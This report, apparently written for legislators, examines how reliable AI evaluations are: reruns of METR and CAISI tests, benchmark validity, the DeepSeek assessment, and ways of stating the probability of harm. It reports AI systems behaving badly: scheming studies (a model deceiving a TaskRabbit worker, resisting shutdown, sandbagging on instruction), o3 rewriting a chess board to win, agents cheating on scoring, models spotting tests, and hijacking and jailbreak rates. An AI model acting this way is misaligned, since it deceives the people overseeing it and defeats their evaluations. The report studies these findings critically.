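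A model's name alone does not identify which version was tested. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI measured the abilities of several American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores, and then switched the safeguards on to measure security. To check its set-up, CAISI first reproduced two results that Z.ai had reported.

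Evaluators often run a model as an agent, inside a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, switched from one such program to another and ran five models on the same tasks in both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two of the five did significantly better in the old program.

The number of attempts matters because models are inconsistent. METR runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that completes a task half the time has a 98 per cent chance of completing it at least once in six attempts. A team that reports the best attempt will therefore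 publish a much higher score than one that reports the average.

METR also looks for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Another team that followed every other step but accepted the automatic scores could get a higher result.

### How far apart two scores can be

Suppose a model completes 62 of 100 tasks that an evaluator drew at random from a larger pool. The standard error is

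√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points,

and the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 52 to 72. If a second team draws 100 new tasks and gets 55, it has not contradicted the first. The second score has its own margin of error, so the two would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The scores should be closer if the second team uses the same 100 tasks, because chance differences between sets of tasks no longer affect them. Suppose the model always completes 45 of the tasks, never completes 21, and completes each of the other 34 half the time. Its average score is 62, and only those 34 tasks make the score vary. The standard deviation is √(34 × 0.25), or about 2.9 points, and two runs will rarely differ by more than 8 points. A rerun score of 55 is still just compatible with a first score of 62, but a rerun score of 50 would suggest that the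 second team had changed something.

This matters for the "if-then" rules that Bommasani's group suggested. If a rule applies to models that score 60 or more, the first team's result triggers it and the second team's does not, although both tested the same model. Drafters can reduce this problem by requiring more tasks. With 400 tasks, the interval around 62 narrows to about 57–67. Drafters should also specify what happens when the interval includes the threshold. Otherwise, a company could keep commissioning tests until one came out below 60.

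### Obstacles to a rerun

When companies withdraw old models, outsiders can no longer test them. After METR changed its tasks, it made new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had published estimates for. Some of the others were no longer available, while the rest needed too much work or were too weak to affect the trend. Assessors can save every answer a model gives, so that another team can at least check the scoring.

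Private test questions also make results harder to repeat, but public ones may end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. CAISI therefore uses some tests that it does not publish. On benchmarks chosen by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its V4 Pro model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI ran its own set of tests, including private ones, and found in May 2026 that V4 Pro performed more like an American model released eight months earlier. Leaked questions cannot explain the whole difference, because V4 Pro also did poorly on a public cybersecurity test for which DeepSeek had not reported results.

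Outsiders cannot check a private test, so they have to trust whoever wrote it. One compromise is for a neutral body to keep the test items and let other researchers run models on them without taking copies. NIST is starting a programme that offers researchers a "sequestered testbed", which could serve this purpose if critics of the government's results can use it.

Restricted access also makes test results hard to repeat. CAISI tested versions of American models with their safeguards switched off. Few outsiders can get those versions, so most can run CAISI's tests only on the public ones, which may refuse some tasks.

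A company can keep evidence from the public even after an outside evaluator has seen it. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR concluded AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

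METR handled this well by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, which is another reason to let cleared reviewers see it.

Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, as the UN panel warned, so two teams may get the same result from a model that behaves differently in real use.

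### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. It has "construct validity" if its scores are good evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. A benchmark can give the same score every time and still lack construct validity, for example if it is meant to test reasoning but mostly measures memory.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, used keywords and an AI model to reduce these to 522, and asked 29 experts to make the final selection and assess it. They found that:

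- only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models;
- 53.4 per cent presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure;
- 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness";
- fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

The first figure means readers of about five in six papers could not tell from the published comparison whether a gap like 62 to 55 was due to chance.

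Many benchmarks also took at least some of their items from whatever source was convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A high score would not predict how well a model copes with larger numbers. Another example is GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid for school maths, but are more doubtful about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

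The review has limits, most of which Bean and colleagues acknowledge. It omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and these may be the ones legislators hear about most. Two reviewers separately assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so other experts might have produced somewhat different percentages. A result can also be correct without a statistical test, and a gap of 40 points on a thousand questions hardly needs one. Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, but they want benchmark creators to explain the items they skip.

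Assessors can also compare benchmarks with one another. Scores on two tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and should be less closely related to scores for other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 benchmarks.

### Scheming and the talking apes

Validity is hardest to establish when researchers test what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. Some of the most alarming research concerns "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield, Luettgau and their colleagues worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models itself, so they were not hostile to the field.

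The ape research began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted many of Nim's signs. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was a repeated request for an orange. Other researchers had remembered the impressive moments but had not counted how often the animals produced nonsense.

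Summerfield and colleagues criticize the scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated language. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

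The lack of control conditions is a more important problem. In one experiment, researchers told a model to underperform on dangerous questions, and it did. This shows that models follow instructions, which should worry governments much less than a model that underperforms without being told to. In other experiments, researchers gave a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task no matter what and to shut itself down, and reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless scenario, such as choosing which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as often over desserts, the shutdown result probably reflects confusion about instructions.

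Defenders of the research can rightly reply that one example is enough to show that a model can deceive people, even if it does not show how often this happens. The researchers who ran one of the criticised experiments, on insider trading, made the same point when they called their result an "existence proof". Defenders can also point out that a model that deceives people because of a badly written prompt can do real damage, and that companies will write bad prompts. These replies support a claim about what models can do under pressure, but legislators deciding how urgent the problem is also need to know how often models deceive people in ordinary use.

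Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. They credit the field with high standards for sharing data and code. More papers now include control conditions, and some researchers have registered parts of their analysis in advance. Some results are stronger than others. In an experiment on chess, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which is hard to dismiss as an anecdote. DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8 per cent, although the researchers reported that both models "often" hacked the game. Their definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves.

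A year later, the UN panel wrote that AI systems had violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down. An assessor who cites such a finding should also report how often the violations happened, what instructions the model had, and what it did in the control condition.

### Reporting standards, joint tests and registration

Reporting standards are meant to stop evaluators from leaving out such details. McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They wrote it because reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the criteria. The companies had published these reports before STREAM existed, so any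 gaps reflect common practice at the time rather than broken promises. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to STREAM and to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

A reporting standard such as STREAM makes a bad test easier to spot, though it cannot fix one. A legislature could require any assessment it commissions to follow STREAM or explain each departure. Bean and colleagues ask something similar of benchmark creators.

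The British and American national institutes tested a model together before its release, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, and have since run another joint exercise, according to NIST. When two teams test the same model and get different scores, they can compare settings and find the cause, which is difficult for someone who has only the published report. An international network of institutes has published a list of key practices and open questions. NIST has issued guidance on the statistics of evaluations and is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift.

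When these bodies reach the same result, their tests can look more independent than they are. METR and CAISI both use Inspect, a testing program that the UK institute developed. This makes their results easier to compare, but an error in Inspect could affect the results of all three bodies. At least one rerun of an important test should use different software.

Registering methods in advance guards against selective reporting, which the other remedies do not address. Evaluators can run 20 benchmarks and publish only the five that suit their argument, even though every number they publish is correct. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it had the results for V4 Pro. It would be better still for evaluators to file the list, settings and scoring rules with an outside body, because readers could then check that nothing had changed. The largest laboratory uplift study filed its plan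 this way.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had directed it to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. The plan also asked it to assess security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" that might come from using those models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks.

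| What CAISI measured | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model led on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work |
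| Jailbreaking | With a common trick, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Propaganda | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

CAISI published a 69-page report, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. Many of the benchmarks were public, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so outsiders could try to repeat much of the work, except for the tests that CAISI kept private.

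Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim is a loose summary of the ability scores. The second is a policy conclusion about all foreign AI, but CAISI had tested the models of one Chinese company. A legislator who read only the announcement would have struggled to separate the finding from the policy.

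The cost finding also became broader as people repeated it. It concerned one American model, GPT-5 mini, but NIST wrote in its summary that DeepSeek lagged behind "U.S. models" on cost, and Tom's Hardware reported that the American models cost around 35 per cent less. The hijacking figure was also easy to misread because the announcement gave no underlying rates. "Twelve times more likely" could mean a rise from 1 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 96 per cent. The jailbreaking result is more useful because NIST gave both percentages.

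Soon after the evaluation, Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told reporters he hoped it would win more bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The hijacking result is relevant to that bill because an official's AI agent might read a malicious email.

Eric Hartford, a developer who makes uncensored AI models, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objected that nobody could verify the private benchmarks, that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, and that it had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He also argued that the evaluation blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded model, which need not send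 data anywhere.

The point about bias is a good one, because a test that measures only Chinese government narratives cannot show which country's models are more slanted overall. Hartford's point about open models is weaker than he suggests, because CAISI included gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, although one model makes for a limited comparison. He also spent much of the essay rebutting claims of spyware and backdoors, which NIST had not made in its announcement.

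CAISI's later work is the best evidence on whether its policy aim determined its findings. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. This time it explained how it chose the American model. It excluded any that performed significantly worse or charged significantly more per token (a small unit of text), which left only one. In July it reported that none of its publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An evaluator that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have little reason to publish either result.

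The 2026 evaluations were also easier to check. CAISI published intervals, described its settings and explained how it combined the benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescaled the ability scores so that each 400-point increase means ten times the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 Pro completed a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would complete it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas. An evaluator who gave more weight to science would have found a smaller gap, because GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and V4 Pro 90 per cent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 78 and 44 per cent on a private software test.

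None of this changes CAISI's mandate, which is a policy choice. As long as CAISI is told to look for weaknesses in Chinese models, Congress will hear more about weaknesses in those models than about the same weaknesses in American models. Congress could correct this by asking for the same tests, in the same format, on every leading model that federal agencies use.

### How quickly results age

Even a result that other teams can repeat may soon be out of date. METR's "time horizons" are the best-known measure of how quickly AI is improving. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve predicts that the model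 will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

In July 2026 the UN panel cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The shorter figure may not mean that progress sped up, because METR had already published several doubling times in January, depending on which models it counted. The last column shows how much the task length would grow over a two-year Congress if each trend continued.

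| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months (110 days) | about 100-fold |

The UN panel's range roughly matches the first two rows and leaves out the third, the fastest. The November figure is just inside METR's 95 per cent interval for models since 2023 (107 to 161 days), so it may reflect chance or new tasks as well as faster progress. A legislator who plans with the seven-month figure will still expect far less change than one who uses the newest estimate.

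METR's estimates for individual models have also changed, even though the models stayed the same. In January it increased its tasks from 170 to 228 and revised or removed some of the old ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes, while an old version of GPT-4's fell by 57 per cent. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, and in May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks. METR deserves credit for publishing these changes, but anyone who compares horizons without checking their dates and versions may be comparing results from different tests.

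The trend seems to be more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might bias the trend, and the reanalysis could not rule this out.

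Other critics doubt that the horizons describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons were projections from another index of AI ability, so the comparison does not show that METR's own measurements were wrong. But METR also warns that its tasks are much tidier than most jobs and that models do worse on messy ones. In November it asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

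Assessors should report the date and version of each test with its result, and say when the finding will need checking again. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a frontier model will have about three times the horizon of one from six months earlier, and a committee can easily take six months to move from a hearing to a vote. A commissioner could keep part of the budget for rerunning the few tests that matter most to a bill shortly before the vote.

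## Stating how likely a harm is

Rerunning a test just before the vote gives legislators a current score, but not the probability that anyone will get hurt. Estimating that probability requires judging how a model's abilities will combine with attackers' plans, companies' mistakes and governments' reactions. Assessors usually ask experts, whose estimates about AI can differ more than a hundredfold. Some critics conclude that an assessment should not give a probability.

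### Numbers, words and scenarios

A single number is the easiest form to use, because a legislator can compare it with the threshold for action, which is the cost of a measure divided by the loss it averts. But the report has to define the period and the event. A risk of 1 per cent a year is nearly 10 per cent over ten years, and a campaigner can quote whichever figure suits their case. The definition of the harm matters even more, because a newspaper could use "AI disaster" for events with very different probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed an expert panel in May and June 2026, the median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 1 per cent by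 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

A range shows uncertainty, provided the assessor explains what it represents. "1 to 10 per cent" could mean that one expert is unsure, or that two experts disagree, with one sure of 1 per cent and the other sure of 10.

Many official bodies prefer words tied to stated ranges of probability. The table compares the main terms that the IPCC uses for climate science with those in the "probability yardstick" used by British intelligence analysts.

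| IPCC term | Range | UK intelligence term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | 0–5% |

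A 15 per cent risk is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and "highly unlikely" on the British one. The British scale also has gaps, so an analyst who estimates 7 per cent has to round up or down. For AI catastrophes, the bigger problem is that "remote chance", the lowest term on the British scale, covers both 4 per cent and one in a million. A 4 per cent chance of losing $100 billion would justify spending $1 billion to prevent the loss, but a one-in-a-million chance would not. Assessors who use words for rare harms should therefore print the number beside them. They should also rate their confidence separately, as the IPCC does, according to the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

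Giving a separate probability for each scenario avoids the hardest part of the forecast, which is predicting how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to imagine a slow future, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of the mass-death catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent in the slow future and 10 per cent in the rapid one. These figures help a legislator who already has a view on the pace of progress, but anyone else still needs to know how likely each future is.

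Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests separating what experts know from what they don't. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one of the six sides has a star. Your "belief" in rolling a star is therefore 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" of rolling one is 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

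An expert who gives AI catastrophe a 25 per cent probability may have strong evidence on both sides, or almost none. In one of Lohn's examples, the expert has a belief of only 0.1 per cent but a plausibility of 99.7 per cent, because there is hardly any evidence against a catastrophe either. Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are easy to ask, and the answers show where more research would help, but they do not replace a probability. If the threshold for action is 1 per cent, a legislator cannot decide how to vote from a belief of 0.1 per cent and a plausibility of 99.7 per cent.

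*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes replacing the subjective likelihood scores used inside companies with specific, observable criteria. This would make two assessors more likely to agree on a score. Someone would still have to judge how much each criterion adds to the risk.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for refusing

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published on their site AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case for refusing to state a probability. They argue that a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and that a number nobody can explain is not a justification. Their particular concern was restrictions on open AI models, which would burden some companies and users far more than others. They see three ways a forecaster could convince a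 sceptic, and argue that all of them fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Inductive estimates are based on similar past events. An insurer counts accidents among comparable drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

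Deductive estimates come from a trusted model of how something works. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Some researchers have tried to predict human-level AI from the amount of computation in a brain, but their assumptions are much shakier. Their predictions also would not cover the risk of losing control of AI.

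That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. For months, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) tried to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph. Few participants changed their minds, and the reasons they wrote down were mostly speculation about what a superintelligent AI might do.

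Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that forecasters' past success is weak evidence that their estimates of unlikely events can be trusted. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event, and the other does the same except that it never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

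Those enormous figures assume a test in which only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1 per cent. A test made up of rare events would be much quicker. If someone gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events and is right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If none happened, that would therefore be good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is harder to answer. Skill at predicting floods, coups and bank failures may not carry over to AI, which resembles none of them.

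They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who worry about extinction. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That choice depends on which error they consider worse, and legislators are entitled to judge differently.

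### The number a refusal leaves in place

Legislators have to vote whether or not a report estimates how likely a harm is, and each vote implies that the probability is above or below the threshold for acting. If the report gives no estimate, each legislator relies on their own unstated estimate, which nobody can examine.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to stating a figure of their own. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist with an estimate of 15 per cent, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies that an optimist's estimate would be near 0.015 per cent. They also wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan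 and Kapoor want policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked that they also do good if it is high.

Their criticism is decisive against a bare number, but weaker against one given with reasons, a range and a plain statement of how much is guesswork. A committee learns more from such estimates than from having none, even when they fall on both sides of the threshold.

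Any estimate of how likely a harm is depends on assumptions about how people will respond. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody would try to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products easier to control as part of ordinary business. Assessors can instead ask experts for two probabilities of the harm, one if the bill passes and one if it fails, and use the difference to estimate how much the bill would change the risk.

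### How wording changes the answers

Experts' answers also depend on how assessors ask the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047. Another group estimated the same for every occupation, and its combined forecast reached 50 per cent in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they note that the two sets of questions also differed in other ways.

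Researchers' estimates also depended on the form of the question. Those asked to name the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50 per cent put it about 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

Grace and colleagues asked three random groups slightly different questions about the probability that the cause in the table would lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

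| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The surveyed researchers gave a higher probability to losing control of AI than to AI advances causing a catastrophe of any kind, as a smaller group had in 2022. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. The means are also two to three times the medians, so the estimate depends on which one is reported. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The questions had also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

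Non-specialists can be far less consistent. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Participants who saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates.

The survey by Grace and colleagues is good evidence that many people who build AI take the danger seriously. On every version of the question, at least 38 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10 per cent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in thinking that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' guesses. However, the survey is poor evidence of whether the true figure is 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent. Only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, which is normal for such a large survey but could bias the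 results. Assessors who run their own survey should test several wordings on random groups and publish every version.

### Forecasters' records

By 2025 the organisers of the 2022 tournament could check the forecasts on 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent.

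But on the full set of questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much from green technology, including machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected far too little, AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open maths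 problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd's conclusion holds best for benchmarks and mathematics. Most forecasters had expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an older forecasting tournament, where participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in other measures, such as computing power. Forecasts over shorter periods have also been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The main error was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected AI to score 62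 per cent and it scored 82.

### From capability to catastrophe

In the tournament data, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between how accurately forecasters predicted AI's progress and their estimates of existential risk. The more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates.

The probability of a catastrophe depends on how capable AI becomes and on what would happen if it became that capable. Forecasting records test only the first of these. The panel's scenario figures show how much it matters. Treat the slow and rapid futures as the only possibilities, with catastrophe risks by 2100 of 2 and 10 per cent. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance should put the overall risk at

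0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

If that person raises the chance of rapid progress to 50 per cent because of recent events, the overall risk rises to 6 per cent. A forecaster who expected slow progress therefore has a reason to revise a low estimate upwards. But FrontierMath results don't test the estimates of 2 per cent risk under slow progress and 10 per cent under rapid progress, because those depend on how people, companies and governments would cope with very capable AI.

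For the same reason, the superforecasters' errors about benchmarks do not show that their estimate of 0.38 per cent is wrong or that the experts' 3 per cent is right. Assessors should read the reasons forecasters wrote for their estimates. A low estimate needs replacing if it relied on AI being bad at mathematics for decades, but the errors do not weaken one that relied on the difficulty of killing everybody.

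### A model of deaths from biological attacks

Assessors can make an estimate easier to check by splitting it into parts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, does this with a model that multiplies six factors. The model covers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people that start an epidemic and kill more than 10,000. It uses separate figures for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. In the table, entries with three figures follow that order.

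| Factor | Baseline | With strong AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People with the money and background | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Unchanged |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Share who would overcome practical obstacles and avoid the police | 67%; 26%; 26% | Unchanged |
| Number per million who would try in a year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
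| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | Unchanged |

AI help counts as "strong" here if a randomised trial shows that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, and if expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The largest laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, found no rise in success on its main measure.

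In the baseline, the biologists contribute 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67, or about 20,000 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.006 attempts a year. The other two groups add about 0.002, for a total of 0.008. Multiplying that by the 20 per cent chance that an attempt causes an epidemic gives a risk of 0.16 per cent a year. Righetti also ran simulations that drew each factor from a range, and got a median of 0.15 per cent. The 5th and 95th percentiles were 0.02 and 1.4 per cent, so Righetti sees a one-in-twenty chance that the true figure is below that range and the same chance that it is above it.

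With AI help, the annual probability rises to about 1 per cent (range 0.15 to 13 per cent). The main estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 a year (range 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (range 1,200 to 305,000). Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year.

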